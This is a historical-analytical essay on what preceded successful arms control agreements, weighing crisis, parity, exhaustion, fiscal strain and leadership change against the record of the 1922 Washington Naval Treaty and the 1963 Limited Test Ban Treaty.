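# What preceded successful arms control agreements: crisis, parity, exhaustion, economics or new leaders

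## The competing explanations and how they can be tested

The usual definition of arms control comes from the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) describes it as military cooperation between actual or potential enemies to make war less likely, make it less destructive if it comes, and lower the political and economic cost of being ready for it. An arms control agreement is a written commitment between such states to limit weapons, forces or military activities. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an early example. Later ones include the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the SALT I and ABM agreements of 1972 (on long-range nuclear missiles and on defences against them), the Biological Weapons Convention of the same year, the INF Treaty of 1987 (on intermediate-range missiles) and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. People disagree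 about whether such agreements result from a frightening crisis, equal strength, exhaustion after a war, the cost of competing, or a change of leaders.

Schelling and Halperin defined arms control by its aims, so the term covers a wide range of measures. In the United Nations lexicon *Coming to Terms with Security*, Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003) distinguish arms control, which constrains how states deploy and use their forces, from disarmament, which reduces or abolishes them. The wider usage includes both, and it suits a question about causes because a government accepts a loss whether it caps its missiles or scraps them. Confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of manoeuvres, are different because they reduce misunderstanding without limiting any capability.

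Arms control agreements are rare. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Fewer still were real bargains, because the count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Arming, by contrast, is normal. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) puts world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output. Because agreements are rare, a condition that is nearly always present cannot explain them by itself.

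### From an agreed text to a binding one

Here, a successful agreement is one that states signed and that entered into force, regardless of whether they obeyed it or how long it lasted. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* sets out the usual rules. Signing a treaty that requires ratification confirms the text but does not yet bind the state, although it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound later, by ratifying, which gives its government time to win any approval it needs at home. The treaty then enters into force on the terms written into it. A treaty between two parties often does so on the day they exchange ratifications, while one with many parties usually needs a fixed number of consents, and sometimes the consent of particular states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, first signed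 in 1996, was still not in force when an expert panel of the United Nations (2007) reviewed such arrangements.

The date of the decisive concession, the move by one side that removed the last main obstacle to an agreed text, is a better guide to an agreement's causes than the date of the signing ceremony, when the bargaining is already over. If a cabinet gives up its demand for inspections in March and the leaders sign in October, a crisis in June may have sped up the signing, but it cannot explain why the cabinet gave way.

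Inspections are one form of verification, which the United Nations panel described as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Verification is meant to detect violations early enough to respond, to deter them, and to build confidence among those who comply. The tools range from satellites and overflights to declarations, chemical sampling, routine visits to declared sites, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors go at short notice to a place the host never declared. Coe and Vaynman argue that access good enough to expose cheating may also expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. If no level of access is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two sides cannot reach a deal, however frightened, poor or evenly matched they are. Any of the explanations that follow might therefore be right about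 why leaders wanted an agreement and still not explain why they got one.

### Five explanations and two rivals

The crisis explanation is that a near-disaster frightened leaders into agreement. Schelling and Halperin worried about a war that each side starts because it believes the other is about to, and a crisis lets leaders feel how that might happen. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), cites the historian Arthur Schlesinger as saying that President Kennedy's urgency late in the Cuban missile crisis came more from fear of human error than from fear of what the Soviet leader intended. A local Soviet officer had just shot down an American spy plane against Moscow's wishes. If this kind of fear produced an agreement, leaders should have dropped an earlier demand soon after the crisis, and their private letters or minutes should give the danger as the reason. The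 terms of the agreement are also evidence, because a leader who fears accidents and garbled messages has much more reason to want a hotline than to want fewer missiles.

Parity means rough equality in the forces at issue, but writers often use the term in two senses without distinguishing them. Rivals have numerical parity when they own similar numbers of a weapon. They have parity in retaliation when each could absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return, which is possible even with very unequal arsenals. The argument that parity favors agreement starts from Tulliu and Schmalberger's observation that states usually prefer to limit the arms in which others have the advantage. While one side leads, it resists a cap, and the side behind resists a freeze that would make its inferiority permanent. Once they are level, the same ceiling restricts both about equally. According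 to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), much Chinese writing similarly treats balance and symmetry as part of what "strategic stability" means, and concludes that classic arms control theory does not apply directly to China and the United States, whose power is unequal.

If parity explains an agreement, the weaker side should have refused limits while it was behind and accepted them after catching up, and the stronger side's own estimates should show that its lead was gone. Equal numbers in the final text are not enough evidence. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, points out that states also negotiate for advantage, by seeking limits on the weapons in which their rival is strongest. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, argues that American negotiators did this in START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on strategic arms, by winning cuts to the Soviet missiles they most feared while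 keeping their own high-technology forces comparatively unrestricted. A signed agreement is therefore weak evidence that the parties were equal, or even that they thought they were.

Exhaustion and fiscal strain are easy to confuse, because both make governments want to spend less on arms. Exhaustion is a society's unwillingness to go on competing after a costly war, while fiscal strain is pressure on a government's budget or economy from the cost of the competition. Either can occur without the other, since a rich country can be exhausted by war and a country that has not fought for decades can be under fiscal strain. Exhaustion should be visible in election results, petitions and rejected naval or army bills, and ministers should be telling each other that the public will not accept more. It should also fade as the war recedes, and it should reduce support for arms in general rather than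 for one class of weapon.

If fiscal strain led to an agreement, finance ministry records should contain projections that the programme was unaffordable and instructions to negotiators to trade away the expensive systems first. But arms always cost money, so expense alone can't explain why an agreement happened. Coe and Vaynman start from the puzzle that states usually race even though a deal could nearly always leave both sides richer. The fiscal explanation therefore needs evidence that the burden had recently become heavier, or the state less able to carry it, and that the government chose a treaty over the simpler course of quietly cutting its own forces.

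The last explanation is leadership change, the arrival of a new leader or ruling group in one of the rival states. The obvious mechanism is that the new leader wants something different. Jervis, writing while Mikhail Gorbachev still governed the Soviet Union, credited recent progress in arms control more to internal Soviet change than to new technology, clever ideas or shifts in the balance of power. Vaynman argues that a new leader also affects the adversary, which becomes less sure of its old hostile assumptions and so more willing to risk a deal. Under either mechanism, the concession should come after the change in leadership. Under the first, there should also be evidence that the new leader overruled officials who defended the old position. If the predecessor was already about to concede, the new leader did not cause the concession.

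Slogans about crises or new leaders tend to leave out two other possibilities. One is that the weapon was of little use. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank with a long record of scepticism about arms control, mocks the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. If the sceptics are right, successful agreements should mostly cover weapons that the generals could do without. The evidence would be military assessments, written before the talks, that rate the weapon poorly, or a decision by one side to give it up before being offered anything in return. The other possibility is a shared worry about a third state. Two rivals may limit a weapon chiefly to keep others from getting it. This idea dates from the start of the field. The 1960 *Daedalus* issue *Arms Control*, the founding collection of essays, had a chapter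 on bringing Communist China into an agreement and another on the smaller powers. The evidence would be private talks in which the rivals discuss the third state by name, and treaty terms that restrict a newcomer much more than the two of them.

These explanations often turn up together. Cameron describes a body of historical work on President Reagan's turn towards engagement with Moscow in the 1980s. In it the turn follows the "war scare" of 1983, comes under pressure from antinuclear campaigners, and owes something to the rapport between Reagan and Gorbachev. That is a crisis, a protest movement and a new leader, all offered for the same change of policy. (Cameron doubts that the policy changed as much as these historians think.)

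### Four tests

Four questions help to sort such a pile:

- Did the supposed cause come before the decisive concession?
- Do records show decision-makers acting on it?
- Had the same side refused the same text before?
- Did the same condition occur elsewhere without result?

Checking whether a proposed cause came before the concession can rule an explanation out but cannot confirm it, because everything else that happened in the previous ten years did too. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, a guide to testing causes within a single case, calls this kind of check a "hoop test". The test is still useful because popular accounts often date an agreement by its signing and credit whatever was in the news that year, which may have come after the concession.

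Records can provide stronger evidence, such as minutes that show a leader privately telling colleagues to drop a demand because of last month's scare. Such minutes come close to what Collier calls a smoking gun, evidence that confirms an explanation if found and only somewhat weakens it if absent. But officials choose their reasons to suit their audience, so they talk about money to a finance minister and about peace to a peace delegation. Papers they wrote before the decision, for colleagues who did not need persuading, deserve more weight than speeches and memoirs. Some governments' records are scarce, and Maurer remarks on how few documents historians have from the Soviet side.

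The nearest thing in diplomatic history to a controlled comparison is a case where a government accepted an agreement it had earlier refused. If it accepted the same text three years later, the terms cannot explain the difference, and usually only a few other things changed in between. If the terms had improved, the better offer may fully explain the acceptance, without a crisis or new leader. Texts are seldom identical, so researchers normally have to compare them clause by clause, starting with the clause that had been blocking agreement.

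Evidence for one explanation is not necessarily evidence against the others. In a 2019 addendum, Collier discusses Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations can operate together, or one can contain another. For instance, fiscal strain might lead a new leader to adopt a new policy, in which case there is no point in asking which of the two was the real cause. Better relations between the rivals also make it harder to identify the cause. Tulliu and Schmalberger record a standing objection to arms control, that it works best when tensions are falling and states need it least. Improved relations might produce both the agreement and the friendlier tone that people later credit for it, or the negotiations might have improved relations.

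### Why studying only successes misleads

The question about other occasions is needed because studying only successes can mislead, as Geddes (1990) showed with economic growth in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing countries, among them Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, found that all of them tightly controlled their workers, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries for repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia alone, repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the larger set it accounted for 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries, which the earlier scholars had not examined, had repressed their workers just as often.

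The same thing can happen with treaties. Here are nine invented rivalries, with what happened in the two years before each side had to decide.

| Rivalry | Serious crisis | New leader | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes |
| D | yes | no | no |
| E | yes | no | no |
| F | yes | yes | no |
| G | yes | no | no |
| H | no | no | no |
| I | no | no | no |

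A crisis preceded two of the three agreements in A, B and C, and a new leader also preceded two, so those cases alone cannot show which explanation is better. Comparing them requires the other six rivalries, which reached no agreement. Across all nine, two of the six rivalries with a crisis reached agreement, as did one of the three without. The rate is one in three either way, so crises make no difference in this invented world. New leaders do seem to matter, since agreement followed in two of the three rivalries that had one and in only one of the six that did not.

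Successes alone can show that a condition is not necessary, because a necessary condition is present in every success. A single agreement reached without a crisis (rivalry C) is enough to show that a crisis is not necessary. Testing whether a condition is sufficient requires looking at failures, because a sufficient condition always brings success. Rivalries D, E, F and G each had a crisis but reached no agreement, so a crisis is not sufficient. Most conditions that historians propose are neither necessary nor sufficient. Historians usually claim that these conditions raise the odds of success, and six or seven treaties are far too few to measure those odds with any precision. Geddes noted that even the larger comparison did not disprove the theory about labour, since another factor might have hidden a real effect.

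Failures are also harder to find than successes, because no signing marks them. The fairest method is to pick occasions by the supposed cause, such as serious crises or moments when rivals drew level, and only then look up what followed. These occasions should include rivalries in which neither government would even talk. There is some reason to exclude them, since according to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, the technical problems of a treaty only become worth discussing once both sides are open in principle to a deal. But a crisis or a new leader is supposed to create that openness, so excluding the cases where it never appeared removes most of the evidence against the explanation.

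## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: exhaustion after war and the cost of battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty is the best evidence that exhaustion and expense can bring rivals to agree. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it on 6 February 1922, and it took effect when they deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923. According to the preamble, printed in the State Department's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the signatories wanted to help maintain peace and to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament". The treaty limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), the largest and most heavily armed warships of the time. When the talks began, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning a new generation of them.

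### Three programmes and three budgets

The American programme was the largest. President Woodrow Wilson had started it during the war and refused to cut it afterwards. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Wilson thought the United States would have to rely on its own arms if it stayed outside the League of Nations, so he insisted on building until it joined. U.S. Navy historians say his 1919 proposal would have added more than 50 first-line vessels and made the fleet larger than Britain's. Warren Harding, who won the 1920 election for the other party, also wanted a big navy.

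Japan's answer was the "eight-eight" fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. Its naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, when it took almost a third of all national spending. In January of that year, an opposition politician told the Japanese parliament that the army and navy together took 48%. The economy shrank by an estimated 8% in 1921. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who had won approval for the fleet, complained that national wealth had not grown in proportion to naval spending and said, "I am at my wit's end." He reacted to the American invitation by saying that there was no chance of building the eight-eight fleet, so he wanted to scrap it "when given a chance" (Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*).

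Britain had ended the war with the strongest navy and intended to keep it that way. But its economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and newspapers that normally supported the navy were attacking government "squandermania". Since 1919 ministers had told the armed services to assume there would be no great war for ten years, which justified deep cuts. In December 1920 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, told colleagues that a decision to compete with American shipyards would be the biggest since 1914. He feared that the United States might retaliate by demanding harsh terms on Britain's war debts.

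The United States could best afford a naval race, but Congress resisted one. On 14 December 1920 Senator William Borah of Idaho introduced a resolution asking the president to negotiate with Britain and Japan to halve naval building for five years. Borah had led the fight against joining the League, and he wanted to show that a country could stay out and still disarm. The Evening Post's *Reduction of Programmes* (1921) reported that a committee approved an amended version in January. A week later, according to the Press Association's *Disarmament*, Borah told the Senate that finishing the capital ships alone would cost a prohibitive $640 million. Hansard (1921) records a member of Parliament asking Lloyd George on 30 May about the Senate's unanimous vote in favour.

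According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Harding resisted, wavered and then gave in. In July his government sounded out the other powers about a conference. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge found that Harding still felt strongly about building six battlecruisers, and Harding told a friendly journalist that if the others refused to agree, the United States would race them to build warships. He also had in mind that a refusal would help him get the money for the ships from Congress.

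### From Hughes's offer to Japan's concession

Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921. He reminded the delegates that the Hague conference of 1899 had produced only a resolution on limiting arms, and then surprised them with a detailed plan that listed ships by name. Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, set out what each navy would give up:

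| Country | New capital ships to give up | Their tonnage | Tonnage of older ships to scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 under construction | 618,000 | 227,740 |
| Britain | 4 planned | 172,000 | 411,375 |
| Japan | 7 begun or with materials assembled | 289,100 | 159,828 |

Japan would also drop eight ships that it had planned but not started. The United States had already spent over $330 million on its 15 ships, and some were more than 80% complete. No country would build capital ships for ten years. After that, the three navies would replace old ships only up to totals in the ratio 5:5:3.

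The plan did not need inspectors, because battleships were hard to hide and each government would tell the others the tonnage of every new ship and the dates it laid the keel and completed the ship. This spared the negotiators the dilemma over access that Coe and Vaynman describe. Hughes left out naval aircraft because a country could easily adapt commercial aircraft for naval use.

Japan accepted the plan in principle but wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60%. Japanese planners had calculated that they needed 70% to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had reached much the same figure, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, and wanted to keep Japan below it. Hughes argued that his plan only froze existing naval strength. In the State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he put the true ratio nearer 10:5 than 10:6,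 counting the work already done on unfinished ships. When naval experts from the three countries compared figures, they disagreed mainly about whether to count those ships.

On 2 December Kato told Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that he still thought Japan deserved 70% but was looking for a way to justify 60% at home. He suggested a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. Hughes replied that he might consider a freeze, but only if Japan accepted the naval plan and a Four-Power Treaty, in which the United States, Britain, France and Japan would respect one another's Pacific islands. *Memorandum of Conversation*, a later American record by Pell, preserves the minutes.

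Japan made the decisive concession within days. The American ambassador in Tokyo reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that Foreign Minister Uchida was yielding on the ratio as part of a wider settlement that included fortifications. The Privy Council, the emperor's senior advisers, had heard the plan that morning and understood that Japan would not insist on 70%. The diplomatic record shows that Japan accepted the ratio as part of a trade, although the Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* called its acceptance unconditional.

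Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had listed for scrapping. The Japanese public had largely paid for it by subscription. In return the United States finished two more battleships and Britain got permission to build two.

Hughes gave up little by accepting the freeze, since he believed that Congress would never pay for major bases at Guam or in the Philippines. Japan benefited greatly from it. An American critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), thought the freeze mattered far more than the ratio, because the Japanese fleet could now take Guam and most of the Philippines within about two weeks of the start of a war.

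American officials had also been reading Japan's telegrams, because Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a secret codebreaking office in New York, had solved the Japanese delegation's cipher. Nedved (2023), in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, says the decrypts showed that Japan would settle for less than its negotiators were asking. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a history by the US National Security Agency, says that some decrypts revealed arguments inside the Japanese government in time to be useful, while others arrived late and repeated the newspapers, but that overall they helped the Americans hold Japan to its minimum. The decrypts cannot explain why Tokyo's minimum was 60%. The codebreakers probably affected how the two sides divided the gains more than whether they reached a deal.

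### Why the three governments agreed

No near-disaster preceded the conference. Eric Edelman, writing for the think tank CSBA in 2021, attributes the initiative largely to a widespread belief that the naval race between Britain and Germany had led to the First World War. Lloyd George feared that racing the United States could end the same way. Leaders' fear of a race came from a war that had ended three years earlier, so the treaty shows that a crisis is not necessary for agreement.

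The ratio gave Britain and the United States numerical parity in capital ships, although Britain had to give up its lead. It also fixed Japan's inferiority, which a weaker state should refuse according to the parity explanation. Japan did refuse for about three weeks. Costlow quotes the reply that senior officers in Tokyo sent when Kato asked for their views during the talks. They considered 70% "absolutely mandatory", but warned that if the conference failed, a keener race would follow and Japan "cannot compete with the United States numerically". Kato argued that a ratio of 10:6 would constrain the Americans. A state that is behind can have good reason to accept a freeze if it expects to fall further behind without one, so building capacity mattered more here than the number of ships afloat.

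That reply is strong evidence for the cost explanation, because the officers wrote it privately, while the decision was still open, and it went against what their own service wanted. Uchida gave the Privy Council a different reason, that Britain, the United States and France would stand together and Japan must not be isolated. Both reasons may have been sincere. But between mid-November and early December Japan's finances hardly changed, while the freeze and the Four-Power Treaty were new. The finances therefore explain why Japan could not afford to let the conference fail better than they explain why it gave way that week.

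New leaders do not seem to have caused the agreement, although they had taken office in two of the three countries. Congress pushed Harding into the conference. Takahashi Korekiyo, who strongly favoured cutting arms spending, became Japan's prime minister that November after his predecessor's assassination. But he had already been finance minister, and Kato had wanted to drop the eight-eight fleet before Takahashi took over.

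The sceptics' argument that states give up only useless weapons fits the older ships, but not the new ships they gave up, which their navies badly wanted. The critic of 1922 reported that some American naval authorities had wanted for years to get rid of 15 of the 17 old battleships that the United States agreed to scrap. Lloyd George thought that the age of the capital ship was over, but his admirals disagreed, and so did Japan's. On the day Japan accepted 60%, Kato Kanji, a senior naval officer (and no relation of the minister), shouted in tears that war with America had begun.

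Harding's opening speech cited both exhaustion and financial strain, describing "a war-wearied world" in one paragraph and a world "staggering with debt" in another. Comparing the countries helps to separate the two causes. Japan had done little of the fighting in the First World War, but the naval race severely strained its budget, so its decisive concession owes much more to money than to exhaustion. In the United States, the critic of 1922 saw the popular reaction against armaments that usually follows a great war, and the country was rich enough to go on building. But taxes also mattered to American opinion, and in *William E. Borah on the Necessity for Naval Disarmament* (1921), Borah attacked the race chiefly on those grounds. Britain had suffered terribly in the war and was short of money, and the evidence does not show which weighed more.

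France's experience suggests that exhaustion helps produce agreements only up to a point. According to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), Hughes told the French ambassador on 5 December that the war had left France in a different position from the three powers that could continue competitive building. Nothing could happen until those three agreed. France had to wait, because a country whose navy is too damaged to compete has little to offer in exchange for other countries' restraint.

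Costlow concludes from the British and Japanese budgets that the treaty mostly confirmed cuts governments had already decided on. This is partly right, especially for Japan, but it leaves out why they made the cuts by treaty. British ministers feared that if they economised alone, the American programme would leave them behind. An agreement let each government save money without falling behind the others, and it stopped work on American ships that were well on the way to completion. Congress might have refused to finish them anyway, but neither Britain nor Japan could count on that.

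### Cruisers and the end of the limits

Hughes had also proposed total tonnages for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, in the same 5:5:3 ratio, but the final treaty left them out. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and its guns to 8 inches, but a navy could build as many cruisers as it liked. Navies that still wanted an advantage sought it in cruisers. Japan's new heavy cruisers were faster and more heavily gunned than their American counterparts, according to the historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, and the Japanese navy intended them as substitutes for battleships.

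Japan still saved money. In Hansard (1925), Britain's navy minister estimated that Japan's navy took about 15% of national spending in 1924–25, roughly half its share in 1921. Lower spending with continued rivalry fits the fiscal explanation better than exhaustion, since a society tired of arms should have lost interest in cruisers too. The United States came closer to losing interest. Congress was reluctant to pay for new warships through the 1920s and 1930s, although Costlow attributes this partly to an expectation that the next treaty would limit or scrap them.

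The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, and naval officers in all three countries resented it. Japan then demanded full parity. A State Department telegram of 1934 reported that Japan's foreign minister had publicly doubted that limiting navies by ratio was rational. Britain and the United States refused the demand, and Japan left the next naval conference. The limits lapsed on 31 December 1936, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

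Economic hardship helped create the treaty but did not preserve it. Edelman notes that the Great Depression brought to power increasingly authoritarian governments in Japan and central Europe that wanted to rearm. The dispute over Asia also outlasted the treaty. Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that arms control cannot by itself improve relations between rivals, and Japan's planning supports her argument. While its diplomats were negotiating the limits, Japan changed its defence policy to treat the United States as an inevitable enemy rather than a hypothetical one.

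In 1936 Britain suggested keeping the freeze on Pacific fortifications as a separate agreement. According to Pell's record of the American discussion, an admiral pointed out that the United States had failed to fortify the Philippines in 38 years, and a general called the islands indefensible. The Americans still rejected the idea. Norman Davis, who chaired the meeting, said that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific for a pledge of political stability and had got "extreme political instability" instead.

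## The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963: how much was due to the Cuban missile crisis

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is the best-known arms control agreement to follow a crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. On 5 August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it entered into force on 10 October. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, call it the first negotiated agreement to regulate the nuclear competition between the superpowers. But the three governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and seven weeks before the crisis the Soviet Union had rejected a nearly identical treaty.

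### Fallout and the argument over inspectors

On 28 February 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. Its makers expected a yield of 8 megatons, but it produced 15, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died, and radiation certainly played a part in his death, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. In May President Dwight Eisenhower complained to his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The same year India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (Duck of Minerva, 2022) recounts how countries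 without nuclear weapons increasingly supported the idea through the 1950s.

Moscow first proposed a test ban in 1955, in a disarmament plan that would also have closed every foreign military base. Kimball and Boese regard most of both sides' offers in those years as propaganda. The talks became more serious in 1958. The Soviet Union announced in March that it was halting its tests, and scientists from East and West met in Geneva that summer to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn and opened negotiations on 31 October.

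Underground tests were the main difficulty. A test in the air leaves fallout that other countries can detect, but an underground test produces only a tremor, which may look like a small earthquake. The United States wanted the right to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders thought the teams would spy, with some reason, since Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. An American mistake made the disagreement worse. New data in late 1958 seemed to show that many more earthquakes would look like explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought. Air force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that the error took years to come out.

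Even so, by the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a time. The three leaders planned to meet in Paris in May, and still had to settle how long the suspension would last and how many inspections each country would accept. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the resulting crisis ended the chance of a deal.

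### What Moscow refused before Cuba

Leaving out underground tests would get round the argument over inspectors. Both sides proposed some version of this before the missile crisis:

| Date | Proposal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | United States and Britain: ban tests in the atmosphere first | Moscow refused |
| September 1961 | United States and Britain: ban tests in the atmosphere, without inspectors | Moscow refused |
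| November 1961 | Soviet Union: ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and suspend underground tests, all without inspectors | Washington and London refused |
| August 1962 | United States and Britain: ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Moscow refused |
| July 1963 | Soviet Union: ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Washington and London accepted |

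In 1959 Eisenhower asked Khrushchev whether they could start "with a prohibition of nuclear weapons tests in the atmosphere", but Khrushchev insisted on a ban on all tests. The offer of September 1961 came two days after the Soviet Union broke the moratorium, during a dangerous dispute over West Berlin. Khrushchev rejected it within a week, and on 30 October his scientists exploded a 50-megaton bomb. The United States resumed underground tests in September 1961 and atmospheric tests in April 1962. The four nuclear powers, which had included France since 1960, carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

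By then neither side thought that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water needed inspectors. They still disagreed about underground tests. Moscow wanted to suspend them on trust, but Washington would not accept a suspension it couldn't check. That leaves the question of why Khrushchev in 1963 stopped insisting that underground tests end too.

James Goodby, who drafted most of the August 1962 text, described its origins in an interview for ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections. He and his colleague Thomas Pickering wrote a comprehensive treaty and a limited one. They took the limited treaty through five drafts with the British, and on 27 August the American and British governments offered the Soviet government a choice between the two treaties, but it rejected both. Goodby thought the Soviet government was by then already moving towards the confrontation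 over Cuba. In April, American officials had suspected that it was "marking time" on the test ban, as if it expected something to happen.

### From Cuba to East Berlin

As the crisis ended, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that "perhaps now, as we step back from danger" they could make real progress on disarmament, and named a test ban as a priority. On 19 December Khrushchev replied that he would accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil.

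Khrushchev's offer of inspections predated the missile crisis, although it looks like a concession the crisis produced. According to a chronology in Time, Moscow had accepted inspections in principle in 1957. The Soviets usually proposed three a year until late 1961, when Khrushchev withdrew the offer. He explained his later change of mind by saying that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat on 30 October 1962 that two to four inspections would be enough. He did not cite the danger of war. Dean denied the claim, and on 28 December Kennedy replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten.

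Negotiators met in New York in January 1963. The chief American delegate had authority to settle for five inspections, but the Soviet side would not go above three. Before agreeing on a number, the Americans wanted to know what inspectors would be allowed to do, but the Soviets wanted to settle the number first. Goodby doubted that the Senate would ratify a treaty with only three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would add "not a single one".

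On 15 April 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to Khrushchev that the West had come down from about twenty inspections to seven, but "we have reached an impasse". They offered to send senior envoys to Moscow (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, State Department Office of the Historian, 1963). Khrushchev complained that same month that Washington was treating his country as a second-class power, according to Wenger and Suri's *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente* (2000). Six months after the crisis, the two sides were closer on the number of inspections but still not close to a treaty.

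In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It addressed the fears raised by the missile crisis much more directly than a test ban did. Wenger and Suri quote Kennedy telling his National Security Council in January 1963 that if the Soviets had had only an hour or two to act, their response "would have been spasmodic" and might have led to nuclear war.

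Kennedy announced the Moscow talks in a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. He called for an easing of the Cold War and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. The promise was also convenient. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an official account from 1963, explains that the United States expected another series of Soviet atmospheric tests soon and could not be ready with its own until the summer of 1964.

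American officials did not expect much from Moscow. At a meeting on 13 June, Averell Harriman, Kennedy's chosen envoy, suggested that if the Soviets were going to refuse, he should either stay at home or treat the trip as propaganda. About a day later, Khrushchev mentioned a partial ban to the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak. He made the decisive concession in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, saying that since the West was obstructing a ban on all tests, he would sign one covering the atmosphere, space and water. He also called for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but did not make clear whether he would sign the test ban without it.

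### The meeting of 15 July

Khrushchev received Harriman and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, in the Kremlin on 15 July. According to the American record, the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three inspections early in the meeting and said he would not agree to even one. Harriman assured him that the United States had no plans to use inspectors as spies. Khrushchev answered that he wouldn't trust a cat that promised to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. He said that a ban that left out underground tests needed no inspection and that he was ready to sign it, and Harriman saw no point in arguing.

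Coe and Vaynman's idea that inspection can reveal a country's weaknesses to its enemy fits this exchange well. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The negotiators never found a level of access that would satisfy the American Senate without alarming Khrushchev. They avoided the problem by banning only the tests that each country could detect from outside the other's borders.

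The treaty allowed underground tests, so weapons development could continue. Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising a large programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Robert McNamara, his secretary of defense, had pointed out in 1962 that a limited ban would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Underground testing went on for three more decades. The American government also kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests until 1993, at a cost of at least $1.6 billion.

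The rest of the talks took ten days. According to *July 1963*, a list of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian, the negotiators spent much of that time on France, which had not come to Moscow, on a withdrawal clause, and on how governments the United States did not recognise could join. They initialled the text on 25 July, and the Senate approved it by 80 to 19 on 24 September. Goodby said the text was his 1962 draft "with very minor changes".

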